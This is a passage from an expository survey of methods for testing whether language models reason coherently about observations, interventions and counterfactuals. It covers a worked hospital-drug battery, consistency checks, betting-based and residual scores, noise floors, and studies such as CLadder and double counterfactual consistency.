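The story's numbers must also make the answers for seeing and for doing clearly different. Potash kept only stories in which the outcome rates differed between groups by at least 0.10 to 0.15 and the main probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9. The second condition matters because almost any set of answers looks coherent when the probabilities are near 0 or 1.

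The questions also have to include every term of an equation that the probabilities should satisfy. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked for the probability that a stock's return on a future day would fall in a given range. One experiment compared sets of eight questions. In some sets, the probabilities of certain pairs of events should have added up to the probability of a single event that was also in the set, while in others the pairs were spread out so that no sum was complete. The sets with a complete sum showed more incoherence, as expected, because the model's answers had one more equation to violate.

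Next, the tester writes matched questions for seeing, doing and imagining:

- Among patients who took the drug, what share recovered?
- If the hospital gave every patient the drug, however ill they were, what share would recover?
- Among patients who did not take the drug and did not recover, what share would have recovered if they had taken it?

Matched pairs of problems help to locate a failure. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) used pairs built on the same piece of code. In the counterfactual version, the model had to infer a hidden variable from what had happened, while the prompt for the interventional version revealed it. QwQ-32B and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025, were nearly perfect on the interventional coding problems and scored less than half as well on the counterfactual ones. Since the code was the same, the gap came from having to infer the hidden variable.

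Each question should go to the model in a fresh context, without the other questions or answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from 2025, was clearly incoherent when Andrews and Sarkar asked one question per session, but its incoherence fell almost to zero when they put all 14 of their one-day questions into a single prompt. A single prompt mostly tests whether a model can make a visible list of numbers add up. Lin and colleagues, whose check changes a question and then undoes the change, normally run all the steps in one response. They warn that a model trained to pass the check might learn just to repeat its first answer, and they describe a slower version that gives the model only the previous answer at each step.

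Mistakes in the questions can also look like mistakes by the model. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used a language model to generate related questions, then made another call to reject any set that lacked the intended logical form, such as a pair in which the "negation" was not the opposite of the original.

### Turning replies into probabilities

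The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. But stated numbers often cluster at the extremes, and a model that starts at 100% cannot raise its estimate. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) compared a single stated estimate with five estimates that the model weighted itself. In all 15 model set-ups, the five-estimate format reduced the share of answers at the extremes, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points. But in most of them it also made the answers respond less to new information, by as much as 13.7 points.

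Estimating a probability by counting repeated answers, as Plečko and colleagues did, works only if the model gives each answer about as often as its probability implies. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that a model asked 300 times to name one travel destination gave only two different answers, but gave about 35 when asked once for a list with probabilities. Similarly, a model asked whether a random patient would recover if everyone got the drug might answer "yes" every time because recovery is the more likely outcome. The count would then give a probability of 1.00 instead of 0.70.

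*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons disagree about whether stated numbers are better than the probabilities a model assigns to its next token (a word or piece of a word). It finds that which does better can depend on how the comparison is made. The tester should use the same method for every question in a battery, because otherwise a residual may reflect the difference between the two methods.

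A program then has to extract the number from each reply. Some replies contain several numbers between 0 and 1, so the program can pick the wrong one, and that error could be counted as incoherence. When Potash improved the extraction rules, 125 recorded answers from Claude Haiku 5.5 changed, and a person checked each one.

### Controls

Asking exactly the same question several times shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed, but it can miss instability that paraphrases and irrelevant remarks reveal. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five of Andrews and Sarkar's runs 95% of the time, so averaging the runs removed little of its incoherence. But the answers became less coherent when they added an irrelevant remark to the prompt, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%.

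Paraphrases also provide a baseline for judging real changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1% of answers, so the first figure is little evidence of sensitivity to gender. In their main comparisons, they make each paraphrase alter about as many words as the change being tested, since larger edits could cause larger shifts. They also recommend comparing probabilities rather than counting changed answers, because a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 is a real shift that leaves the answer the same.

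A set of causal checks needs two more controls. One is a question about something the intervention should not change, such as how many patients are severely ill if everyone gets the drug. The other is about something that must change, such as the recovery rate when everyone rather than nobody gets it. A model that ignored interventions would pass the first control and fail the second, while a model that changed its answer whenever a prompt mentioned an intervention might do the reverse.

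Finally, testers often invent the names of people, places and variables, as Potash did, so that a model cannot answer from memory.

### A battery for the hospital

Suppose the prompt gives the table of 1,000 patients and the hospital's causal graph, and states that any intervention changes only who takes the drug. It also states that the drug never prevents a recovery, so the counterfactual question has a single answer. Three invented respondents answer the ten questions in the test.

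The noisy answerer reasons correctly, but its replies scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The tester asks each question 25 times and averages the replies, which reduces the typical error to 0.01. The fully confused answerer treats every question about forcing the drug on people as a question about those who happened to take it. The partly confused answerer makes this mistake only for overall recovery rates and the counterfactual. For simplicity, the two confused answerers have no noise.

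| Question | Correct | Noisy | Fully confused | Partly confused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Among patients who took the drug, what share recovered? | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2. Among those who did not take it? | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 3. If everyone were given the drug, what share would recover? | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 4. If nobody were given it? | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
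| 5. If everyone were given it, what share would not recover? | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 6. What share of patients are severely ill? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7. If everyone were given the drug, what share would be severely ill? | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 8. If everyone were given it, what share of the severely ill would recover? | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9. What share of the mildly ill? | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
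| 10. Of those who neither took it nor recovered, what share would have recovered with it? | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The tester then computes a residual for each of eight checks.

| Check | Noisy | Fully confused | Partly confused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers 1 and 2 average to the overall recovery rate, 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Answers 3 and 5 add up to 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
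| Answer 3 is between 0.29 and 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Answer 8 equals the rate in the table, 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Answer 7 equals answer 6 (nothing should change) | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Answer 3 exceeds answer 4 by 0.20 (something must change) | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Answer 3 is the average of answers 8 and 9, weighted by answer 7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Answer 3 equals 0.60 + 0.19 × answer 10 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

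The last check works because 60% of patients recover anyway and the drug never prevents a recovery. Any extra recoveries must come from the 19% who neither took the drug nor recovered.

The fully confused answerer passes the averaging check, because 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. It makes the same mistake about severity as about recovery, so its answers are consistent with each other. It fails the severity check, because a drug given afterwards cannot change severity. The partly confused answerer gets severity right but fails the averaging check. A set of checks that included only one of these two would miss one of the confusions.

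If the prompt left out the graph, the tester would have to drop the fourth, fifth and sixth checks, and the fully confused answerer would fail only the last check. If the prompt also left out the statement that the drug never prevents a recovery, that answerer would pass every remaining check.

Current models sometimes make the partial mistake. Potash gave seven models from 2026 five stories about charging batteries, with two interventions in each. Five of the models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, gave answers that almost exactly matched their own back-door adjustments. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 each made the mistake once, on the same story. DeepSeek answered 0.6735 instead of the correct 0.605, and GLM answered 0.375 instead of the correct 0.275. Both wrong answers were exactly the observed rates, although each model had correctly answered all the questions needed for the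 adjustment. With only five stories per model, these results give only a rough idea of how often the mistake happens.

### Four ways to score the same answers

The simplest score is the share of checks passed within a tolerance, such as 0.05, that the tester set before seeing the answers. Other scores are the average residual, a comparison with sampling noise, and the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the answers.

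| Score | Noisy | Fully confused | Partly confused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks passed | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Mean residual | 0.009 | 0.084 | 0.061 |
| Largest residual, in standard errors | 1.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Guaranteed profit per £1 staked | £0.005 | £0.15 | £0.04 |

(The third row assumes that the confused answerers' averages are as noisy as the other one's. The profit row uses only the three checks that compare the answers with each other and not with a figure from the prompt.)

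The share of checks passed is easy to read but depends heavily on which checks the tester includes. Both confused answerers pass 63% of the checks despite getting the main question badly wrong, and adding eight more checks of the "do these add up to 1" kind would raise that to 81%. The checks also aren't independent. Answer 3 appears in five of the eight, so one mistake can cause several failures. It is therefore better to report each type of check separately before combining them.

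The mean residual reflects the size of each violation, but it shrinks as the tester adds easy checks. It also depends on the scale used. On the ordinary probability scale, moving from 1% to 2% counts as much as moving from 50% to 51%. Potash measures residuals in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where moving from 1% to 2% counts about as much as moving from 33% to 50%. The partly confused answerer's gap between 0.58 and 0.70 is 0.52 in log-odds.

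Comparing residuals with sampling noise shows which ones chance could explain. Each of the noisy answerer's averages has a standard error of 0.01, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 0.014. Its residual of 0.02 on the must-change check is only 1.4 standard errors from zero. The partly confused answerer's residual of 0.12 on the averaging check would be about nine standard errors from zero. Running many checks raises the risk of a false alarm. With seven independent checks at the usual 5% level, a perfect answerer would fail at least one about 30% of the time. With a very large sample, even a residual of 0.01 becomes statistically significant when it is too small to matter, so the tester needs a tolerance as well as a significance test.

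Andrews and Sarkar use a betting score that goes back to a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. The score treats each answer as the price of a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. A set of answers is coherent if and only if nobody can guarantee a profit by combining bets at those prices. The partly confused answerer's prices are £0.58 for "recovers if everyone gets the drug", £0.25 for "severely ill and recovers" and £0.45 for "mildly ill and recovers". A trader buys a third of the first ticket and sells a third of each of the other two. The payouts always cancel, and the trader keeps (0.25 + 0.45 − 0.58)/3 = £0.04.

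This profit is also the distance from the answers to the nearest coherent set, measured by the largest change to any one answer. Here, moving each of the three prices by 0.04 makes them coherent, with 0.62 = 0.21 + 0.41. For interventions, the distance is the more useful reading, because nobody could settle bets on both giving the same patients the drug and withholding it.

Andrews and Sarkar found that guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold among 15 models, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The score can only stay the same or rise as the tester adds questions, so it is not comparable between batteries of different sizes. Searching for every possible combination of bets also becomes impractical for large sets of claims. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, limits the trader to a few related claims at a time, and includes bets on the same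 claim in two wordings. He also warns against taking a low score as success. After training to remove incoherence, a model with 7 billion parameters had almost none left, but it was also nearly certain about most items. (A model that gives the same number to every question raises a related problem.)

### Tolerances in the forecasting checks

Paleka and colleagues face the problem of tolerance directly, because they want one standard for ten different checks. Four of them require that:

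- the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1
- two wordings of the same question get the same probability
- P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B)
- P(A) is the average of its probabilities given B and given not-B, weighted by how likely B is

The last has the same form as the averaging check for the hospital.

Their betting score assumes a market maker who adjusts prices as the trader bets. For answers p and q to a question and its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

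−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

When two answers should total 1, answers of 0.50 and 0.60 score about 0.01, which is the cut-off for failure. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 are also off by 0.10 but score about 0.057. The score penalizes errors more heavily near certainty, where a difference of ten percentage points matters more.

The other score is based on a hypothetical forecaster who simulates the world 400 times and counts how often each event happens. A set of answers fails if its violation exceeds 2.58 standard deviations of this forecaster's noise. The number 400 was chosen to set how strict the test is, not to estimate how noisy the tested model is.

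The two cut-offs were set to agree on simple pairs such as 0.50 and 0.60, but the scores can disagree on other cases. On questions from prediction sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the weighted-average check 47% of the time by the betting score and 69% by the other. A failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing which scoring rule and cut-off were used.

The choice of checks also affects how well a battery's score correlates with accuracy. Paleka and colleagues compared consistency with the Brier score, the average squared error of a forecaster's probabilities. Among their forecasters, built on models from 2024, inconsistency on the multiplication check had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from prediction sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. They also adjusted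 GPT-4o-mini's answers to satisfy particular checks, which made the answers more consistent on those checks but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks.

### Telling noise from a real mistake

An average residual can hide whether a model's answers are unstable or consistently contradictory. Suppose the averaging check gives residuals of +0.12, −0.10 and −0.02 under three wordings of the same questions. The answers are unstable, but the residuals average to zero, so the averaged answers satisfy the rule. If the residuals are instead +0.12, +0.11 and +0.13, the answers contradict each other under all three wordings, so rewording the questions won't help.

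Potash separates the two by asking some questions in three wordings. The noise is estimated from how much each item's residual varies between wordings, and the persistent part from what is left after averaging:

persistent² = average of (mean residual)² − noise²/3

The subtraction removes the noise that remains in an average of three. On questions where models had to infer a hidden fact from evidence, such as whether a news source was careful, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same mean residual, 0.26 in log-odds. GLM's persistent part was 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero, and Gemini's was 0.28, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.40. Averaging over wordings would remove much of GLM's incoherence but little of Gemini's.

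Noise can also come from the evidence in the prompt, and then even a perfect reasoner will give some wrong answers. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented causal worlds. In the 50 test worlds, raising X always raises Y, but a hidden common cause makes them move in opposite directions in data collected without interventions. In one version of the test, the prompt contains four records, each showing the result of one intervention on X. The model predicts Y at five settings of X, and the tester fits a line to the predictions. A slope above 0.05 counts as correct, one below −0.05 as reversed, and anything between as flat.

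Each record is a single random draw, so four unlucky ones can point the wrong way. Xun simulated a perfect predictor, one that always fits the best line through the evidence, and found that it still got the sign of the effect wrong 26% of the time. Averaging its predictions over several freshly drawn sets of evidence lowered the rate:

| Sets of evidence averaged | Wrong signs from a perfect predictor |
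| --- | --- |
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 8 | 9% |

Repeating the same prompt eight times would not have this benefit, because the bad luck is in the records.

The remaining 9% is the noise floor, the error rate to expect from a model with nothing wrong with it. That is four or five reversals in 50 worlds. A model with 25 million parameters that was given only intervention records reversed the effect in four worlds, which is no worse than the floor. One that was also given ordinary observations reversed it in 19, which a 9% error rate would produce less than once in ten million tries. With only one set of evidence per world, a perfect predictor would be expected to make 13 reversals, and a tester who assumed a floor of zero might have attributed errors to the first kind of model that came from its evidence.

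The hospital battery avoids this problem by giving the full table and treating those 1,000 patients as the whole population. The prompt could instead report a small randomised trial, with ten patients given the drug and ten not. In about 12% of such trials, fewer patients would recover with the drug than without it. A model that read those trials correctly would report that the drug looked harmful, so the tester should either score the model's answer against what the trial showed or average over many trials.

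## The case for judging a model by whether its own answers agree

Three of the eight checks in the hospital battery compare a model's answers only with each other. Some researchers would build the whole test from such checks, because they work even when nobody knows the right answer, as is the case for most questions about interventions. No government, for example, will assign schooling to countries at random to find out how it affects child mortality. Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Compatibility*, add that some of the necessary experiments are ill-defined as well as expensive or unethical. Testers can invent stories with known answers, but Lin and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of human work and there are far too many possible hypotheticals to cover.

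Looking for contradictions avoids this shortage. True answers never contradict each other, so if a model's answers do, at least one of them is false. The tester does not learn which one, but can be sure the model has made an error as long as the rule that the answers break applies.

Checking whether a model's answers agree also separates how well it reasons about interventions from what it knows. The earlier model answered 0.78 instead of 0.70 because it believed that too few patients were severely ill. Suppose a second model has the right share but answers 0.58 because it confuses intervening with observing. Their errors are 0.08 and 0.12, so a test of accuracy would show little difference between them. But the first model's other answers average to 0.78, which matches its answer, while the second model's average to 0.70, which contradicts its 0.58. Better facts about the hospital would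 therefore correct the first model's answer but not the second's.

### Earlier uses on pictures and causal graphs

Researchers had already used agreement to test other kinds of program. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, tested programs that edit a picture to show what it would have looked like if something had been different, such as a handwritten 3 that had been a 7. Nobody has the true alternative picture, so they turned the axioms for counterfactuals into three measurements:

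- Composition: if the program is told to change nothing, how far is its output from the original?
- Reversibility: if it changes the digit and then changes it back, how far is the result from the original? (This assumes that the picture and its causes fix the noise exactly.)
- Effectiveness: if it is told to make a 7, does a separate classifier see a 7?

A program that returned every picture unchanged got perfect scores for composition and reversibility. When told to change the digit, it produced the requested one 10.5% of the time, about chance with ten digits. Another program drew a new picture without using the original. It produced the right digit 97% of the time, but its composition error was about three times that of a version that used the original. Checks that nothing has changed therefore need to be paired with a check that requires a change, as with the two controls in the hospital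 battery.

Faller and colleagues tested programs that infer causal graphs from data. They run a program on several overlapping sets of variables and check whether a single causal model could account for all the resulting graphs. In their opening example, a standard program infers that X affects Y when it analyses them with one third variable, but that Y affects X when it analyses them with a different one. The two graphs disagree about whether forcing X to change would change Y, so at least one is wrong, and this is clear without an experiment. More data would not remove the conflict, because a coincidence in the example breaks one of the program's assumptions. In their experiments, programs whose graphs conflicted more also tended to make more errors when compared with the true graph.

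Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they hold that passing a test is evidence only if it was possible to fail. They describe a program that puts the variables in some simple order, draws an arrow from each variable to every later one, and adds a hidden common cause for every pair. Its graphs never conflict, because they are too vague to predict the result of any intervention. A language model that answered every question about interventions with "it depends" would also never contradict itself.

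### Changing a question and changing it back

Lin and colleagues call their version of the change-and-undo check "double counterfactual consistency". In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions, of which a quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analog and the rest are OLED. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, correctly answered that 25 were OLED. It then made up a promotion that sold five more smart TVs while the total stayed at 40, and answered 20. When it cancelled the promotion, it answered 25 again. The model passes on this question because its first and last answers match. Its overall score is the share of questions on which those two answers match.

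The model writes both interventions itself, guided by a few worked examples in the prompt. This makes the check easy to apply to new subjects, but the model can fail by writing the wrong question. In another example, Phi-4 had to work out how many bouncy balls a woman bought, given that she had 62 toys in total. It answered 14, then changed the total to 70 and answered 22. Its arithmetic was right at every step, but when it changed the total back to 62, it also reduced the number of stuffed animals from 8 to 6, and so answered 16. Qwen3 8B made the same kind of mistake with a problem about sunscreen, restoring the original schedule but doubling the size of the bottles.

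Lin and colleagues reasonably take such failures as evidence that the check measures the ability to intervene. They also argue that the last answer depends on the middle one being correct, but their television example suggests otherwise. Phi-4 worked out the last answer afresh from the original 40 sets, so it could still have finished with 25 and passed if it had wrongly answered 30 in the middle. The check is good at showing whether a model can keep track of a change and reverse it, but a tester who wants to know whether the model worked out the effect of the change has to check the middle answer separately.

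The experiments covered six small open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-4, Phi-3.5 Mini, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. They used questions from three benchmarks and compared consistency with a strict form of accuracy, which counts a correct answer only if the model gives it twice.

- On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, most models were more accurate than consistent.
- On CruxEval, which asks what short Python functions do, they were generally more consistent than accurate.
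- On MATH, a set of competition problems, both scores were low.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised many GSM8K answers, which would help them answer the original question but not reverse a change to it. The extra work could also explain the pattern, because a consistent model has to write two new questions as well as answer three, and it can make a mistake at any step. The scoring program also requires the two answers to match as text, so it can count the same number in two formats as a mismatch. Whichever explanation is right, the gap between the scores shows that consistency measures something other than accuracy alone.

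If consistency reflects good reasoning, throwing away inconsistent answers should improve accuracy. Lin and colleagues tried this by having each model repeat the whole procedure until its first and last answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average.

| Questions | Effect on accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| GSM8K with a condition added that changes the reasoning | Substantial gains |
| GSM8K with irrelevant information added | Substantial gains, except for the Qwen models |
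| CruxEval with a hypothetical change to a string | Gains for the Llama models, losses for the others |
| Original GSM8K | Little or no gain over showing the model worked examples |
| Original CruxEval | Gains for the Llama models and Phi-3.5 Mini |

The Qwen models did worse on the irrelevant-information problems because the worked examples disrupted their usual way of reasoning. When Lin and colleagues replaced the examples with instructions, filtering helped those models too. On CruxEval, the hypothetical versions were already hard, and models often failed when they then had to invent and reverse a further change. The gains on GSM8K are encouraging, but the comparison methods got only one attempt at each question, so some of the benefit may come from having several attempts. A comparison with a simple majority vote would have shown whether it does.

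### Lists of effects that almost never conflict

The case for agreement assumes that false answers tend to contradict each other, but for one common type of question they hardly ever do. Jahn and Janzing (2026), in *Evaluating bivariate causal statements based on mutual compatibility*, study lists of pairwise effects, such as the effect of women's education on fertility and the effect of fertility on child mortality. They chose pairs because these are easier for people, and apparently for language models, to judge than whole causal graphs.

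Under the assumption of a linear causal model, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise. The noise in different variables may be correlated, which allows for hidden common causes. If the tester knows the correlations in the data, and all the claimed effects run in one causal order, then any complete list of effects fits exactly one such model.

Three variables are enough to see why. Suppose that education affects fertility and that both affect child mortality. All effects are in standard deviations, so −0.6 means that raising education by one standard deviation lowers fertility by 0.6. Let a be the claimed effect of education on fertility, b the effect of fertility on mortality, and c the total effect of education on mortality. The total consists of a part that goes through fertility, a × b, and a direct part, d:

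c = ab + d, so d = c − ab

If a model answers a = −0.6, b = 0.4 and c = −0.7, the direct effect d is −0.7 + 0.24 = −0.46. If it instead answers c = +0.2, meaning that educating women increases child deaths, d is +0.44. This answer for c is strange, but it doesn't contradict the other two, because some value of d will always make the three answers fit.

Jahn and Janzing therefore score how plausible the implied model is. They postulate that adding variables should usually leave less correlation for hidden causes to explain, since some of the previously hidden causes are now in view. Country data from the Gapminder Foundation show how this works. The correlation between fertility and child mortality is 0.82. An effect of 0.4 accounts for part of that and leaves 0.42 for common causes. Education is one such cause. It contributes a × d = −0.6 × −0.46 = 0.28, which leaves 0.15 for causes that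 remain hidden. The score is the fall in the square of this leftover amount, added up over all pairs of variables:

score = (0.82 − b)² − (0.82 − b − ad)²

The other two pairs contribute nothing here, because no variable in the model comes before education. Five invented lists show what the score can and can't detect.

| List | a | b | c | Implied d | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
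| Sensible | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.46 | +0.16 |
| Education raises child mortality | −0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 | +0.44 | −0.29 |
| Correlations copied from the data | −0.86 | 0.82 | −0.82 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Nothing affects anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fertility lowers child mortality | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.94 | +1.06 |

The third row shows the error of confusing seeing with doing, which the bounds from the consistency axiom can never detect. Here a model that makes this error can never score above zero, however many variables there are, because if every effect equals the corresponding correlation, hidden causes have nothing left to explain in any pair. But the score of −0.01 is so close to zero that the warning is easy to miss.

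The last row is a bigger problem because it has the effect of fertility backwards, yet scores nearly seven times as high as the sensible list. The wrong sign creates a large amount of unexplained correlation, and education then explains a good part of it. Jahn and Janzing warn that the size of the score is hard to interpret, and treat only a negative score as evidence against a list.

Even the sign of the score is only weak evidence. Jahn and Janzing prove that true lists score above zero on average, if causal effects are independent of each other and equally likely to be positive or negative. In the three-variable case, a true list scores (ad)² + 2adh, where h is the actual correlation due to hidden causes. The second term averages to zero over many causal models, but it can be negative in a single model. With ad = 0.2 and h = −0.3, a true list would score −0.08. In simulations, the share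 of lists with a positive score fell steadily as Jahn and Janzing added errors to true lists. The score worked best with many observed variables and many arrows between them.

They then tried it on language models, using Gapminder data for 179 countries from 1970 to 2009. The variables were GDP per person, women's education, fertility, child mortality and life expectancy, in that causal order. They gave each model the correlations, asked about each of the ten pairs in a separate prompt, and averaged five answers for each pair. Some models scored no better than effects chosen at random between −1 and 1, and Gemma 3B, a small Google model, scored highest. These results show that the method can tell models apart, but not that Gemma knew the most about development, because the comparison relies on the size of the score, and a set of answers with a glaring error can score higher than a sensible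 set.

Hard contradictions reappear if the tester asks for more than total effects. The tester can also ask for the direct effect, which is the effect of education on child mortality with fertility held fixed. If a model's answers were the sensible list and then −0.1 for the direct effect, they would contradict each other, because the list implies −0.46. Alternatively, the tester can ask only whether each effect exists and assume that effects never cancel exactly. It is then contradictory to claim that education affects fertility and fertility affects mortality, but education does not affect mortality. Jahn and Janzing compute the smallest number of changes that would make a list of such claims coherent. In simulations, this number was close to the true number of errors for many types of graph. It was slightly too low for small or sparse graphs, because a different causal graph sometimes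 fitted the faulty claims better than the true one did.

### Effects that pass through another variable

If education affected child mortality only through fertility, d would be zero and c would have to equal a × b. A graph with a bottleneck of this kind gives the tester a strict rule even for total effects. Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, prove a similar rule for yes-or-no variables. Suppose every route from X to Y passes through C, there are no hidden common causes, and making X true never makes Y false. Then

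PNS(X→Y) = PNS(X→C) × PNS(C→Y)

PNS, the probability of being both necessary and sufficient, is the chance that a cause makes the difference to its effect. In the chain X→C→Y, X makes the difference to Y only if X makes the difference to C and C makes the difference to Y. Separate noise affects the two stages, so their probabilities multiply. If the PNS is 0.8 for X→C and 0.25 for C→Y, it must be 0.2 for X→Y.

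Maasch and colleagues measure agreement and truth separately. They call an answer valid if it is within 10% of the true value, and they call two answers that should be equal consistent if they are within 10% of each other. This allows four types of result. A model that answers 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 in the example is consistent but wrong, because it misjudged one link and reasoned correctly from there. Answers can also be valid but inconsistent. If the true value is 0.2, a direct answer of 0.218 and a product of 0.182 are both within 10% of it, but they are nearly 20% apart.

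Their test used a story about a party where the host hands out sweets. Each guest is happy if they get enough sweets or if certain other guests are happy. The graph runs from Xinyu to Yasmin and has two bottlenecks, Celine and Daphne, so there are four ways to find Xinyu's effect on Yasmin: one direct question and three products. Maasch and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about many different distributions of sweets, such as whether Celine would be happy if Xinyu were happy regardless of what she got, and calculated the probabilities from the answers. They counted a model as valid on a quantity if at least 90% of 1,000 such estimates were within the tolerance.

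Of the seven models, only o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2024, was both valid and consistent. GPT-4o failed almost completely without worked examples. With two examples in the prompt, more than 95% of its products were valid on average, but none of its estimates from the direct question were valid. Phi-3-Mini and four Llama models were neither valid nor consistent.

GPT-4o's result is the best evidence here for checking whether a model's answers agree. It handled short stretches of the graph well, and those answers implied the right value for the whole graph, but its direct answers contradicted that value. A tester could have found this contradiction without the answer key. In its written reasoning, GPT-4o sometimes left out one of a guest's direct causes or stopped partway along the chain. The weaker models' errors also grew with the number of guests between cause and effect. Some disagreement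 over long chains is expected, since three links that are each 10% too high give a product 33% too high.

However, no model was consistent but wrong, which is the result that would most clearly separate reasoning from knowledge. The story may have been unsuited to producing that result because the prompt supplied all the facts. Maasch and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration on one simple problem. Since o1 already solved that problem completely, it could not be used to rank stronger models.

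### Checking a model's explanations against its own judgements

Many causal claims are stated in prose, without numbers. In *Nuance Matters*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models causal claims, such as the claim that global economic integration widens income gaps. They had each model list five factors that would strengthen the claim and five that would weaken it, graded by how much difference they made. Each model then had to rank its own factors. They repeated this for 1,970 claims and 21 models from 2023 and 2024.

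The better models' rankings usually agreed with their original gradings on a factor's direction, but less often on its strength. When GPT-4o compared a strengthening factor with a weakening one, it put them in the right order 96% of the time. When it compared two strengthening factors, its ranking matched its original grading only about 66% of the time (guessing would give 50%). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure was about 80%. Gemma-2B, the smallest model, did no better than guessing on either kind of comparison. These figures don't show whether the original grading or the later ranking was wrong, but someone using such a model to judge which of two factors matters more would have reason to doubt either answer.

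Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, use a model's own probabilities to test a story it has told. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to explain how an imaginary American became homeless long-term, and required each event to be a likely result of the ones before it. The model described a man with untreated schizophrenia who lost his jobs, then his savings and his flat, then had no family to turn to, and ended up on the streets. In separate conversations, they asked how likely each event was to result from the one before. The answers were 0.55, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.2. The model also put the probability that a person is homeless long-term at 0.0005.

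Their score compares how surprising the rest of the story is, once its first event has happened, with how surprising the outcome was to begin with:

1 − log(0.55 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.2) / log(0.0005) ≈ 0.29

A score of 1 would mean that the first event made everything after it certain. This story scores well below 1, mainly because of the 0.05. Losing a flat rarely makes a person's parents die or a sibling cut contact. In the model's story, the sibling had left because of the man's psychosis, so an arrow should have run from the illness to the loss of family. The model's first reply was inconsistent about this loss. Its diagram showed the loss of the flat leading to the loss of family, but its list of arrows left that link out. Haghighat and Janzing found that the version in the list scored higher.

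They chose this example because it was instructive, so it can't show how often models give explanations that conflict with their own probabilities. They also warn that a high score would not prove an explanation true, since the arrows and the probabilities could both be wrong.

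## The case for judging answers against a known causal model

A hospital deciding whether to use a drug needs to know whether it helps and by how much. A language model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong about both. The earlier model put recovery at 58% with the drug and 62% without it, and explained that the drug makes people severely ill. Those answers are coherent, but they imply that the hospital should not use a drug that raises recovery from 50% to 70%. Only a reference answer shows that the model has the direction of the effect wrong and that its estimate of the effect is off by 24 percentage points.

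A tester who writes the causal model's equations before the questions can calculate the right answer to any question about observations, interventions or counterfactuals. If the puzzle may have appeared in a language model's training data, the tester can change the recovery rates and recalculate. The equations even determine the answers to counterfactual questions that no experiment could settle, such as whether the untreated woman's chance of recovering with the drug was 0.29 or 0.5. However, the prompt must contain enough information to work out the answer, or a correct reply is partly luck.

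### From a graph to a question

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, applies this idea on a large scale. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) describes it as a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions, each built on a structural causal model. A program chooses a type of question, gives the variables English names from a story, writes the problem out in words and computes the answer.

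He and colleagues use a story about cholera as an example in their prompts. Poverty affects both whether people like spicy food and whether they catch cholera, but nobody has recorded who is poor. Liking spicy food also affects whether people catch cholera. The company that supplies their water directly affects only whether they like spicy food. Among customers of one company, 50% like spicy food and 64% catch cholera. Among customers of the other, the figures are 45% and 66%. The question is whether liking spicy food makes cholera more likely.

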